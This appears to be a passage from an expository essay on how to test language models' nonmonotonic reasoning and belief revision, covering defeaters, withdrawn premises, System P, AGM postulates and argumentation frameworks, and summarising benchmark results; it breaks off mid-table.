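Whether a new fact is a defeater can also depend on the wording of the question. "Penguins don't fly" is a good reason to stop believing that a particular penguin flies. But most people still accept the general statement "Birds fly", because they understand it to allow exceptions. The same fact would refute "All birds fly".

*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2024) tested how seven open-weight models treated such statements. Each model was given a general statement it had already accepted, a new fact, and the same question again. The new fact was an exception ("Penguins don't fly"), a supporting example ("Owls fly") or something unrelated. Ideally, agreement would have stayed at 100% after the supporting and unrelated facts.

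Agreement fell significantly for every model after every kind of addition. On everyday statements, four of the seven models agreed less than half the time after an unrelated fact was added. Supporting examples lowered agreement less. Only OpenHermes kept its agreement above 85% on both of the study's datasets after unrelated facts were added.

The other dataset used abstract statements such as "Birds have property P". After being given an unrelated fact, five models agreed with the statement less than 20% of the time. This is weaker evidence of bad reasoning, because the conversation presented the model as having already said yes to a statement it had no grounds for. Saying no afterwards could be a clumsy way of withholding judgment, since the model could only answer yes or no.

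The exceptions are harder to interpret. Leidinger and colleagues conclude that the models responded to them in line with human nonmonotonic reasoning. But they also point out that people still accept "Birds fly" after hearing about penguins, while a classical reasoner would reject it. By that account, the models' drop in agreement looks more like the classical pattern. An evaluator using the same test would need to decide in advance whether "Birds fly" means that all birds fly, that most do, or that they normally do, and say so in the question.

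A premise that seems to support a conclusion can also work as a defeater. Suppose that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. It follows that she will study late there. *Belief Revision* (2024) then adds the premise "if the library stays open then she will study late in the library". In strict logic, this only gives another sufficient condition, so the conclusion still follows. But most readers will take it as a reminder that the library might be closed, and so as a reason to doubt the conclusion. Whether the conclusion should stand depends on which reading the evaluator intended.

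### Withdrawing a premise

Withdrawing a premise is different from asserting that it is false. Suppose the premises include "Milo is a cat", and the question is whether Milo is a cat. Withdrawing the premise changes the right answer to "unknown", while replacing it with "Milo is not a cat" changes the answer to "no". Adding the denial without removing the original makes the premises contradict each other. Formal theories of belief revision also distinguish removing a belief from accepting its opposite.

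Withdrawing a reason doesn't always mean giving up the conclusion, because there may be another reason for it. Some tests leave this possibility out. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) edits logic problems by adding support, adding a defeating fact, removing support or adding an irrelevant fact, and the right answer after support is removed is always "uncertain". One very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" to every edited problem and so got all the problems with removed support right. A larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, handled every case of added support correctly but failed every case with removed support or a defeating fact. The main test had only 30 problems, so these results are better evidence about the design of such tests than about models in general.

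*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests how models respond when information is withdrawn. A model first answers a question from a set of facts and rules. The researchers then withdraw some of that information and ask the question again, with the earlier conversation, including the model's first answer, still visible. The test includes withdrawals that should change the answer and withdrawals that should not.

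The simplest task is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The right answer is B. If the researchers withdraw B's priority, the right answer is still B, because B has the highest score. If A had scored 9 and B 7, withdrawing B's priority would have changed the right answer to A.

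All ten open-weight models tested, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. The models often dropped the candidate along with the candidate's priority.

Park and colleagues also adapted three existing datasets. The task in bAbI is to work out where people are after a series of movements, while in FOLIO and ProofWriter it is to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The table gives the models' average accuracy (%), first when they gave only an answer and then when they wrote a short explanation before answering.

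| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with explanation | Should change, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

Writing out their reasoning helped the models most when the answer should stay the same, but they still made many errors. In some explanations for the candidate task, the model seemed to exclude the candidate who had lost priority and compare only the other two. On bAbI, the usual pattern reversed when the models answered without writing out their reasoning, so the results do not show that models always overreact to a withdrawal.

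Low accuracy on FOLIO and ProofWriter after a withdrawal is only partly due to poor revision, because the models had often been wrong before it. On ProofWriter, for example, accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same was 52.7% before the withdrawal and 28.6% after it. Also, whenever the answer should change on these two datasets, it should change to "unknown", so a model that answers "unknown" after every withdrawal would get all of those cases right. The candidate task avoids both problems.

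Even there, individual models' accuracy varied widely around the average. Where the answer should stay the same, Qwen3-14B was right only 17.1% of the time, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B was right 91.1% of the time. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, so its figures don't show how well those models would do.

Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence improved their accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points on cases where the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general instruction to be careful. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) helped much more. It raised the same five models' accuracy on these cases by an average of 32 to 53 points, depending on the dataset, and brought Qwen3-14B from 17.1% to 99.8% on the candidate task.

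Most of that improvement did not carry over to other tasks. On questions where the answer should stay the same, models trained only on the candidate task gained an average of 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI. They lost 3.6 points on FOLIO questions where the answer should change. The models may have learned the pattern of a particular task more than a general habit of checking what evidence is left. An evaluator should therefore test withdrawals on material unlike the training examples and include both kinds of case, so that a model can't score well by always repeating its first answer or always abandoning it.

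### Changing the law or the burden of proof

A change in the governing law can change the right answer even when the facts stay the same. *CrossLex* (2026), a legal test for language models, presents the same neutral facts under different legal systems. No general rule relates the answers across those systems. Two countries' laws may give the same answer for one contract and different answers for the next, so the evaluator has to find out what each country's law requires.

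Dates are more complicated because a legal question can contain several of them. Courts generally apply the law in force when the relevant events happened, not when they decide the case. Changing the date of the judgment should therefore usually not affect the answer, but changing the date of the contract may.

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how badly models can confuse the two. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued after the country's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Half applied the new code and half the older laws. For example, a court deciding a dispute in 2023 might need the older law because the guarantee at issue dated from 2016. They gave samples of these cases to nine models and scored the models from 0 to 1 on whether they chose the right provisions in the right version of the law.

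All nine models scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Missing knowledge did not seem to be the cause, since they scored at least 0.88 on a separate quiz about which version a provision came from. Hints about how the law applies over time helped considerably, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5.

These models would look stable in a test that moved the contract from 2022 to 2016 and gave credit for an unchanged answer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes the same preference for newer provisions in German law, along with the opposite mistake of applying a rule that the legislature has since replaced. An evaluator should state the date of the events and the date of the decision, and check which version of the law applies before deciding which answer to expect.

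The burden of proof affects the answer only when the evidence does not settle a disputed fact. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that a court still decides a case when the evidence is insufficient or contradictory. The burden of proof then determines which side loses. Suppose nobody can establish how old the buyer of the coat was. The shop wins if the buyer has to prove being under 18, but the buyer wins if the shop has to prove that the buyer was an adult. With a birth certificate, the answer would be the same under either rule.

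Moving the burden to a party can therefore hurt that party or make no difference, but it should never help. The question also has to specify which burden is meant. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) distinguishes the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the court. In a criminal case, the defendant may have to produce some evidence of self-defence, after which the prosecution has to persuade the court that it was not self-defence. "The burden is on the defendant" would then be true only of the burden of producing evidence.

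### What silence about a fact means

Many questions leave out facts that could change the answer, and whether a missing fact can be treated as false depends on whether the source is complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a computer service that may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval. If the record is incomplete, the answer is unknown. If the record lists every approval, the service hasn't been approved and may not go live.

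Logicians call these the open-world and closed-world assumptions. An unstated fact is unknown under an open-world assumption and false under a closed-world one. In a local version, the record is complete about some things, such as approvals, but not others.

Six models answered 320 problems under each of the three assumptions, with only the statement of how to treat missing facts changed. That change altered the right answer in 192 of the problems, and each model got between 18% and 99% of those right under all three assumptions. Many of the errors were hard to see from overall accuracy. Mistral Medium 3.5 got 96% of all the answers right, but only 57% when the right answer depended on the record being complete about one thing. It often said "unknown" when it should have said no.

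Readers often have to work out for themselves how complete a real source is. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Absence Is Evidence* that a source also has to cover the whole question. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. A complete index of the conference can justify answering no, but the top 20 search results cannot. Neither can a complete index of the main track, because the paper might have been in another track.

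Min and colleagues tested three models on pairs of questions with the same facts but different descriptions of the source. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" in 41% of the cases where the correct answer was "unknown", and "unknown" in 12% of the cases where the correct answer was "no". Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced these errors to 12% and 8%. But when only the type of source implied that the evidence was partial, no model recognised this more than 28% of the time under any of the main prompts.

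If an evaluator tries to avoid the problem by adding "assume no other relevant facts", the expected answer changes. Without that instruction, someone who knows only that the buyer signed for the coat can reasonably say "probably must pay, but it depends on the buyer's age", whereas an evaluator who adds it presumably wants a plain "must pay".

The instruction to treat every unstated fact as false can also be ambiguous. If the buyer's age is not stated, "the buyer is under 18" and "the buyer is 18 or over" both count as false, so the answer depends on how the rule is worded. Under "a signer must pay unless under 18", the buyer must pay, because the exception does not apply. Under "a signer must pay if 18 or over", the buyer need not pay, because the condition is not met. It is safer to state the missing fact, for example that the buyer is an adult, or to say exactly which kinds of fact the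 description covers completely.

A statement that the facts are complete also changes what counts as an update. If the evaluator states in the first question that nothing else is relevant, then reveals in the second that the buyer is 16, the new fact contradicts the first question. The two questions then describe different cases, as the tax researchers' completed forms did, and each should have its own statement of completeness. To test whether a system revises a provisional conclusion, the evaluator should leave that statement out of the first question and ask what the information so far supports, not what is certain.

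## Choosing logical rules that hold even when conclusions can be withdrawn

Most questions come with no guarantee that other facts are irrelevant, so an evaluator cannot rely on monotonicity to relate the answers. Weaker rules let a reasoner withdraw a conclusion when a defeater arrives but still exclude some combinations of answers. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990) put together the best-known set in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*. They wanted to describe nonmonotonic reasoning by the properties it has, because logicians had mostly described it by its lack of monotonicity.

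### The rules of System P

Kraus and colleagues' central set of rules is System P (for "preferential"). In the formulas below, A |~ C means "if A, normally C", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The horse and party examples are theirs.

- **Reflexivity:** A |~ A. Anyone who takes something as given should accept it. Given that it is raining, it is raining.
- **Left logical equivalence:** If A and B are logically equivalent and A |~ C, then B |~ C. Conclusions depend on what the information means, not on its wording. "Ann and Bob signed" supports whatever "Bob and Ann signed" supports.
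- **Right weakening:** If A |~ B and B entails C, then A |~ C. Someone who expects rain tonight and tomorrow should expect rain tonight.
- **Cut:** If A |~ B and (A ∧ B) |~ C, then A |~ C. Someone who expects rain tonight, and who expects the horse Fireball to win tomorrow if it rains, should expect Fireball to win.
- **Cautious monotonicity:** If A |~ B and A |~ C, then (A ∧ B) |~ C. Someone who expects rain tonight and expects Fireball to win should still expect Fireball to win if it does rain.
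- **And:** If A |~ B and A |~ C, then A |~ (B ∧ C). Someone who expects rain and expects Fireball to win should expect both.
- **Or:** If A |~ C and B |~ C, then (A ∨ B) |~ C. If a party is normally great when John comes, and normally great when Cathy comes, it is normally great when at least one of them comes.

Anyone who expects rain should already have allowed for it when predicting the winner. If rain would ruin Fireball's chances, perhaps because he hates wet ground, they were wrong to expect him to win in the first place.

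All seven rules hold if "normally" refers to the most normal of the situations that fit the information. For example, if it rains in all of those situations, learning that it is raining eliminates none of them. They are still the most normal, so whatever was true in all of them still is. Kraus and colleagues also proved the converse, that any set of conclusions that obeys the rules matches some ordering of situations by normality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), several other approaches lead to the same rules, including one based on degrees of surprise and one based on probabilities arbitrarily close to 1.

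System P leaves out some familiar rules, including transitivity and contraposition, and an evaluator should not require them. Transitivity would allow us to infer A |~ C from A |~ B and B |~ C. It fails for penguins, which are birds but don't fly, even though birds normally do. Contraposition would allow us to infer ¬C |~ ¬A from A |~ C, and combining it with right weakening brings back monotonicity. Contraposing A |~ C gives ¬C |~ ¬A. If A is false, then "A and B" is also false, so right weakening gives ¬C |~ ¬(A ∧ B). Contraposing again gives (A ∧ B) |~ C, for any B. A check that requires both contraposition and right weakening therefore amounts to a general ban on reversals.

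Some logicians still defend contraposition. *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition* (Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona, 2025) argues that the usual counterexamples depend on an "if" that means "even if". For example, in "If the US halts the bombing, North Vietnam will not agree to negotiate", halting the bombing is no reason to expect a refusal. But the three-step proof is still valid, so anyone who keeps contraposition and rejects monotonicity has to give up another rule, such as right weakening.

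### Why expected news changes nothing

Cut and cautious monotonicity together have a simple consequence. Suppose A |~ B, so that anyone who knows A already expects B.

1. If A |~ C, cautious monotonicity gives (A ∧ B) |~ C. Learning B removes no conclusion.
2. If (A ∧ B) |~ C, cut gives A |~ C. Learning B adds no conclusion.

So A supports exactly the same conclusions as A and B together.

System P also limits which new information can reverse a conclusion. Suppose A |~ C, but (A ∧ B) |~ ¬C. The "or" rule, together with right weakening and left logical equivalence, turns the second statement into A |~ "if B, then not C". Since A also supports C, it must support ¬B. New information can therefore change the conclusion from C to ¬C only if the earlier information gave some reason to think the new information was false. The coat example fits this pattern, because people who sign contracts are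 normally adults.

This result is less secure than it looks because it uses the "or" rule, which, as Kraus and colleagues point out, fails if A |~ C means "if A is all I know, I can suppose C". For example, if I know that a test was positive, I have normally seen the result, and likewise if I know that it was negative. But knowing only that it was one or the other is no sign that I have seen the result. They reply that "I know" should then be part of the formula, and that nobody would defend the resulting inference. That answers the logical point, but evaluators often ask models to answer "based only on the information given", which encourages the reading that makes the rule fail. A court can also order payment without finding that the buyer is an adult, because nobody has proved otherwise.

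### A test with three questions

An evaluator can use cautious monotonicity as a consistency check. The evaluator asks a model three questions, each in a separate conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and allows it to answer "yes", "no" or "undecided".

1. A customer signed for a coat and the shop delivered it. Would the customer normally have to pay?
2. A customer signed for a coat and the shop delivered it. Would the customer normally be an adult?
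3. An adult customer signed for a coat and the shop delivered it. Would the customer normally have to pay?

If the model answers "yes" to the first two questions, it should answer "yes" to the third. Any other answer is a violation, because the model already answered that adulthood was to be expected.

Under System P, the three answers in a violation cannot all be right. The model may have misjudged the adult customer's case, or it may have concluded too quickly that customers normally have to pay. It may also have taken the word "adult" as a hint that the case has a complication, since people often mention a fact because somebody has disputed it.

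The test doesn't apply if the model answers "no" or "undecided" to either of the first two questions, so the evaluator should report how many sets of questions tested the rule.

### When high probability is enough

A sensible reasoner can fail this test. Suppose someone accepts a conclusion whenever its probability is at least 0.9, and a courier delivers 100 parcels:

| | Undamaged | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
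| **On time** | 80 | 10 |
| **Late** | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a courier has delivered a parcel. Given the delivery, the parcel has a 0.9 probability of being on time and a 0.9 probability of being undamaged, so the reasoner accepts both conclusions. The probability that both are true is only 0.8, so the "and" rule fails. If the reasoner then learns that the parcel was on time, as expected, the probability that it was undamaged falls to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889, which is below the threshold. Cautious monotonicity therefore fails too, even though the reasoner has calculated everything correctly.

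A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the threshold is t and the two kinds of failure never occur together, the new probability can be as low as (2t − 1)/t. This is below t whenever (1 − t)² > 0, which is true of every threshold short of certainty. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) makes a similar point using the lottery paradox, in which combining accepted claims with "and" leads to a contradiction however high the threshold is.

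Cut and "or" also fail when a reasoner accepts whatever is likely enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, three quarters of vegans are environmentalists and two thirds of vegan environmentalists avoid palm oil, but only half of all vegans avoid it. A reasoner who accepts anything more than 50% likely therefore violates cut. For "or", suppose John and Cathy attended 80 great parties together, and each attended eight dull ones without the other. About 91% of each person's parties were great, but only 83% of the parties that at least one of them attended were, so a reasoner with a 90% threshold violates "or".

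Reflexivity still holds because a statement is certain given itself, left logical equivalence because equivalent statements have equal probabilities, and right weakening because a weaker statement is at least as probable as a stronger one.

The damage to cautious monotonicity is limited, though. *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* gives exact limits on how much certainty a conclusion can lose under each rule. In its example, if Linda comes to a party, there is a 5% chance that it won't be great and a 20% chance that Steve won't come. If both come, the chance that the party won't be great is at most 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%.

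For a reasoner with a threshold of 0.9, the same calculation shows that expected news can raise the chance that the conclusion is false from 0.1 to at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. That is enough to change the answer from "yes" to "undecided", but "no" would require a chance of at least 0.9. With any threshold above about 0.62, expected news cannot turn "yes" into "no". In the coat test, a model that answers "yes", "yes" and "undecided" might be reasoning well with a threshold, but one that answers "yes", "yes" and "no" is not.

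### When default rules conflict

Cautious monotonicity can also fail without probabilities. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, uses rules that apply unless something contradicts them. The logician David Makinson showed that default logic sometimes violates cautious monotonicity. Some systems that reason from earlier cases also violate it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives his counterexample in symbols, which translate into two rules about an office:

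- Ana is normally in the office.
- If at least one of Ana and Ben is in the office, Ana normally isn't.

With no other information, a reasoner can apply the first rule and conclude that Ana is in. It follows that at least one of the two is in, but the reasoner can't use the second rule, because its result would contradict what the reasoner has already concluded.

Now somebody reports that at least one of them is in. The reasoner already expected this, but can now apply the second rule first, conclude that Ana is out, and so block the first rule. There are now two possible sets of conclusions, and a sceptical reasoner, who accepts only what both sets share, no longer concludes that Ana is in.

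The two rules already conflicted. If Ana is normally in, then at least one of the two people is normally in. By cautious monotonicity, Ana is then normally in when at least one of them is, which is the direct opposite of the second rule. Under System P, a violation here shows that the reasoner received conflicting rules, and the reasoner may have applied them correctly.

The original set of conclusions always remains available after expected news, because the news adds only something that the set already contained. A sceptical reasoner can therefore go from "yes" to "undecided" but not to "no". A credulous reasoner, who may settle on either set, can go from "yes" to "no". To prevent this, the evaluator should tell the model to answer "undecided" when two rules conflict and neither has priority. The evaluator can also supply rules that never leave a conflict unresolved. *Axiomatic Aspects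 of Default Inference* reports a theorem that cautious monotonicity holds for simple default rules if every starting point leads to a single set of conclusions.

### Rational monotonicity and the three composers

Cautious monotonicity covers only news that the reasoner expected. It doesn't cover the blue ink, because a signature is no reason to expect blue ink. A stronger rule, rational monotonicity, does:

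If A |~ C, and A does not support ¬B, then (A ∧ B) |~ C.

Under rational monotony, a conclusion should survive any news that the reasoner had no reason to think false. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker found a counterexample to this rule, though many evaluators would find the rule plausible. *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony* (Strasser and Antonelli, 2024) sets out the counterexample step by step.

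Someone believes that the composer Verdi was Italian and that the composers Bizet and Satie were French. They then learn that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. Either both were Italian or both were French, so they no longer believe that Verdi was Italian or that Bizet was French. Nothing they have learned concerns Satie, so they still conclude that Satie was French.

The person also no longer has a reason to deny that Verdi and Satie were compatriots, since Verdi may have been French. Suppose they now learn that the two were compatriots. All three composers then had the same nationality, either French or Italian. The person should therefore withdraw the conclusion that Satie was French and suspend judgment, even though they had no reason to think the new information was false.

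The example doesn't cast doubt on the blue-ink check, because that check relies on knowing that ink colour has no legal effect. A general rule about unsurprising news can't replace that knowledge.

Whether a reasoner obeys rational monotonicity also depends on their policy for accepting conclusions. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) examines a policy that requires a conclusion's probability to keep meeting a threshold as compatible information comes in. That policy satisfies rational monotonicity at every threshold, but it can break the "or" rule at any threshold from 0.5 up to 1.

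### Which rules to enforce

These counterexamples separate the rules that an evaluator can enforce from those that can only pick out answers for a person to read.

| Rule | What can break it in good reasoning | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Nothing, if the question presents the information as fact | Hard check |
| Left logical equivalence | Nothing, if the statements really are equivalent | Hard check |
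| Right weakening | Nothing in the cases above | Hard check |
| Cautious monotonicity, from "yes" to "no" | Choosing one side of an unresolved conflict | Hard check, if the model must answer "undecided" in such conflicts |
| Cautious monotonicity, from "yes" to "undecided" | Probability thresholds, conflicting default rules | Request for review |
| Cut, "and" | Probability thresholds | Request for review |
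| Or | Probability thresholds, "all I know" readings | Request for review |
| Rational monotonicity | The three composers | Request for review |
| Monotonicity, transitivity, contraposition | Ordinary exceptions, such as the 16-year-old buyer | None |

An evaluator can enforce more of these rules by making the question more precise. If the question defines "normally" as "in all of the most normal cases" and specifies which cases those are, the evaluator can treat any violation of System P as an error.

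Even tests of the three safest rules depend on the model's ability to identify the logical connection. A model may give different answers for two complicated statements because it fails to identify them as equivalent, which shows a limit of its deductive ability rather than a mistake about when to revise a conclusion. The evaluator should use simple equivalences to avoid confusing the two.

A few critics even doubt rules that most logicians accept. In *A counterexample to six fundamental principles of belief formation*, Rott (2004) argues that some of the field's most cherished principles are invalid for commonsense reasoning, and traces the failure to a problem in the theory of rational choice.

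### Changing a whole set of beliefs

The AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, concerns how a whole set of beliefs should change. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe its three operations on a set of beliefs K:

- **Expansion**, K + A, adds A and everything that follows from it, even if the result is contradictory.
- **Contraction**, K − A, removes A without adding its opposite.
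- **Revision**, K * A, adds A and gives up whatever is necessary to avoid a contradiction.

Park and colleagues tested withdrawals, which are contractions, but learning that the buyer of the coat is 16 calls for a revision. The Levi identity defines revision in terms of contraction: K * A = (K − ¬A) + A. To accept that the buyer is 16, a person first stops believing that the buyer is not 16, and then adds the new fact.

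The theory has eight postulates for revision. Strasser and Antonelli read A |~ C as "given our initial beliefs, if we learn A, infer C", which makes the postulates easy to compare with the rules above.

| Postulate | Requirement | Related rule |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Accept whatever follows from the revised beliefs | Right weakening, "and" |
| Success | Believe A after learning A | Reflexivity |
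| Inclusion | Add nothing beyond what the old beliefs and A entail | A special case of superexpansion |
| Consistency | Avoid contradictions, unless A is itself contradictory | None in System P |
| Vacuity | If A contradicts no old belief, keep them all | A special case of subexpansion |
| Extensionality | Treat equivalent news alike | Left logical equivalence |
| Superexpansion | After learning A and B, add nothing beyond what B and the beliefs revised by A entail | Or |
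| Subexpansion | If B contradicts nothing believed after learning A, keep all of those beliefs after learning both | Rational monotonicity |

Subexpansion has the same form as rational monotonicity, so the example of the three composers is a counterexample to it too. An evaluator who requires reasoners to satisfy all eight postulates would wrongly fault the person who suspends judgment about Satie.

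The Success postulate requires a reasoner to accept all new information. This is reasonable for facts the evaluator has stipulated but not for everything a user asserts, because a model that rightly declines to believe a false claim would violate the postulate.

The central idea behind the postulates is minimal change, which *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) explains as altering the beliefs as little as possible in response to new information. If the new information is consistent with the existing beliefs, revision is the same as expansion and removes no beliefs.

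Minimal change is easy to misapply to defeasible conclusions because it has to take account of everything the beliefs entail, not only the facts in the question. Someone who fully believes that the buyer must pay, and that minors need not, is committed to believing that the buyer is not a minor. Learning that the buyer is 16 contradicts that belief. An evaluator who checks only that "the buyer signed" and "the buyer is 16" are consistent might wrongly decide that the conclusion "must pay" has to stay.

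It also doesn't determine which belief to give up. In an example that Almeida and Casals adapt, someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. They then learn that Massaguassú is in Brazil. They can't keep all three beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which to drop. The theory relies on ranking beliefs by importance, and Almeida and Casals note that it gives limited guidance on how to obtain the ranking. A check can therefore mark a model wrong for keeping all three beliefs after it learns where Massaguassú is, but not for which one it drops, unless the question makes clear which is the least reliable.

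Recovery, one of the postulates for contraction, is doubtful. It requires that if someone removes a belief and then adds it back, all the original beliefs return. Suppose a shop says that a customer bought a blue woollen coat, then withdraws the whole statement, and someone who relied on it stops believing that the customer bought a coat. Later a neighbour confirms that the customer bought a coat. That belief should return, but recovery would also bring back the belief that the coat was blue and woollen, which the neighbour never mentioned. A test that withdraws a fact and then restores it should either restore the same evidence or expect only part of the original answer to return.

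Doyle (1990), in *Rational Belief Revision*, objected more broadly that such theories set unnecessarily strong standards for correct revision and assume too much about the information available to guide it. That seems right for a general test of language models. The postulates are more useful for suggesting checks on the models than for certifying them.

### How language models handle default reasoning

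In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. The patterns use generics, which are general statements like "Birds fly". The researchers wrote one example of each pattern, used a language model to help produce 19 more, and checked them by hand. The models answered "yes" or "no", and the correct answers came from expert judgments in the literature.

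One pattern tests whether a model ignores an irrelevant exception. Heavy blocks are normally on the table, and blocks A and B are heavy, but A is not on the table. The model is expected to conclude that B is on the table. In another pattern, two defaults conflict. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. The model is expected to draw no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist.

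On the 15 patterns the researchers considered uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 96%. Seven models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and three versions of Code Llama scored 23% or less. The models gave similar answers when the researchers replaced familiar kinds with invented ones such as "zarpies", which suggests they were responding to the form of the argument and not just recalling facts about animals.

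Asking the models to reason in writing made many of them less accurate. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by an average of 11.1 percentage points, although four improved. Much of that drop came from three older models (Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2), which each lost between 33 and 42 points. Without them, the average drop would have been about 5.6 points.

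The researchers read three models' wrong answers to identify the errors. In some answers, the model treated a generic as a universal statement, so that any exception refuted it. In others, it required deductive proof where the question called for a defeasible conclusion, relied too heavily on statistics, or reached a conclusion that conflicted with its own reasoning.

A separate experiment tested the confusion between generics and universal statements. The researchers put eight of the patterns in three forms, illustrated here with the simplest:

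| Question | Expected answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", can we defeasibly infer "Chuck is cute"? | Yes | 80.5% |
| From the same premises, does it deductively follow? | No | 25.1% |
| From "All cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", does it deductively follow? | Yes | 74.8% |

The models mostly answered "yes" to all three questions. Either they treated "Cats are cute" as "All cats are cute", or they did not distinguish "defeasibly" from "deductively". Some may simply have tended to answer "yes".

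The results for some other patterns are harder to interpret. The blocks example becomes contradictory with the word "all", because all heavy blocks are on the table and one heavy block is not. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so the expected answer was "yes", but the models gave it only 30% of the time. A model that refuses to draw a conclusion from contradictory premises isn't obviously misunderstanding generics.

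Kirkpatrick and Sterken also found violations of left logical equivalence, one of the safest rules in System P. Under this rule, swapping the order of two premises should not affect the conclusion, because their meaning stays the same. But one version of GPT-4 Turbo fell below chance on one pattern when the specific premise came first, while Code Llama 13B rose from 0% to about 80% on another.

The tests used models from 2023 and 2024, which developers have since replaced. Rewording the question sometimes changed the results considerably, so part of the failure may be due to the unusual phrase "defeasibly infer".

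An evaluator can't treat all of these patterns as invariants, even those the researchers called uncontroversial. One of them goes from "Birds fly" to "White birds fly". This is a sensible guess when nobody has mentioned an exception, but the same pattern also leads to "Birds that are penguins fly". An evaluator can use the pattern to write individual test questions with agreed answers, but can't expect every pair of answers to follow it.

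People don't accept all the patterns either. In psychological experiments that Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite, people often resisted applying a default to an individual they knew was an exception to another default. One of the "uncontroversial" patterns requires applying it anyway. For example, if dogs are hairy and have four legs, and Fido is a dog with only three legs, the expected conclusion is that Fido is hairy.

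Some of that caution is sensible. Losing a leg has little to do with hair, but a bird that cannot fly may well lack strong flight muscles. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes proposals under which the inference depends on whether a causal or explanatory relation connects the two properties. The form of the argument doesn't show whether such a relation exists.

The general rules have more support from human reasoning. *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference* found that people's answers were consistent with nearly all of System P and with rational monotonicity. Cut failed for one of the two kinds of content tested, and the experiment could not test left logical equivalence. Three further experiments in *Is human reasoning about nonmonotonic conditionals probabilistically coherent?* suggest that people reason nonmonotonically rather than by the classical rules of monotonicity,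 transitivity and contraposition. Agreement among people doesn't make a rule correct. But where experts and ordinary reasoners disagree about a pattern, an evaluator should report a model's score as agreement with the experts, not as its rate of reasoning errors.

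## Working out the expected answer from competing arguments

Logical rules such as cautious monotonicity can show that a model's answers are inconsistent, but they seldom show which answer is right. One way to find out is to list the arguments for and against a conclusion, note which ones conflict, and calculate which survive.

### Arguments, attacks and defence

The standard method comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which aimed to make precise the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a record of which arguments attack which. The method ignores the content of the arguments and uses only the attacks. It needs three definitions:

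- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no argument in it attacks a member of the set.
- A set **defends** an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

For any set S of arguments, let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. To find it, start with the empty set, which defends only the arguments that have no attackers. Add those arguments, then add any others that the larger set defends, and repeat until the set stops growing. With a finite number of arguments, this always ends.

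Dung's example is a quarrel between people from two countries at war. The first says that talks are impossible because the other's government does not recognise his. The second replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either. These two arguments attack each other, since each blames the other side. The first speaker then adds that her government is a terrorist government, which would excuse his government's failure to recognise it. Nothing attacks this argument, so it is accepted first. It defeats the reply and so defends the opening argument, which is accepted next. The first speaker wins only because nobody has answered the charge of terrorism, and the method does not test whether the charge is true.

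### The coat, step by step

The contract example needs three arguments:

- **A:** The buyer signed, so the buyer must pay.
- **B:** The buyer is 16, so the buyer need not pay.
- **C:** The coat is a necessary, so the buyer's age is no defence.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. A's counterattack on B fails because the law ranks the rule about minors above the general rule about signatures.

| Facts | Attacks | Calculation | Expected answer |
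|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | None | F(∅) = {A}, F({A}) = {A} | Must pay |
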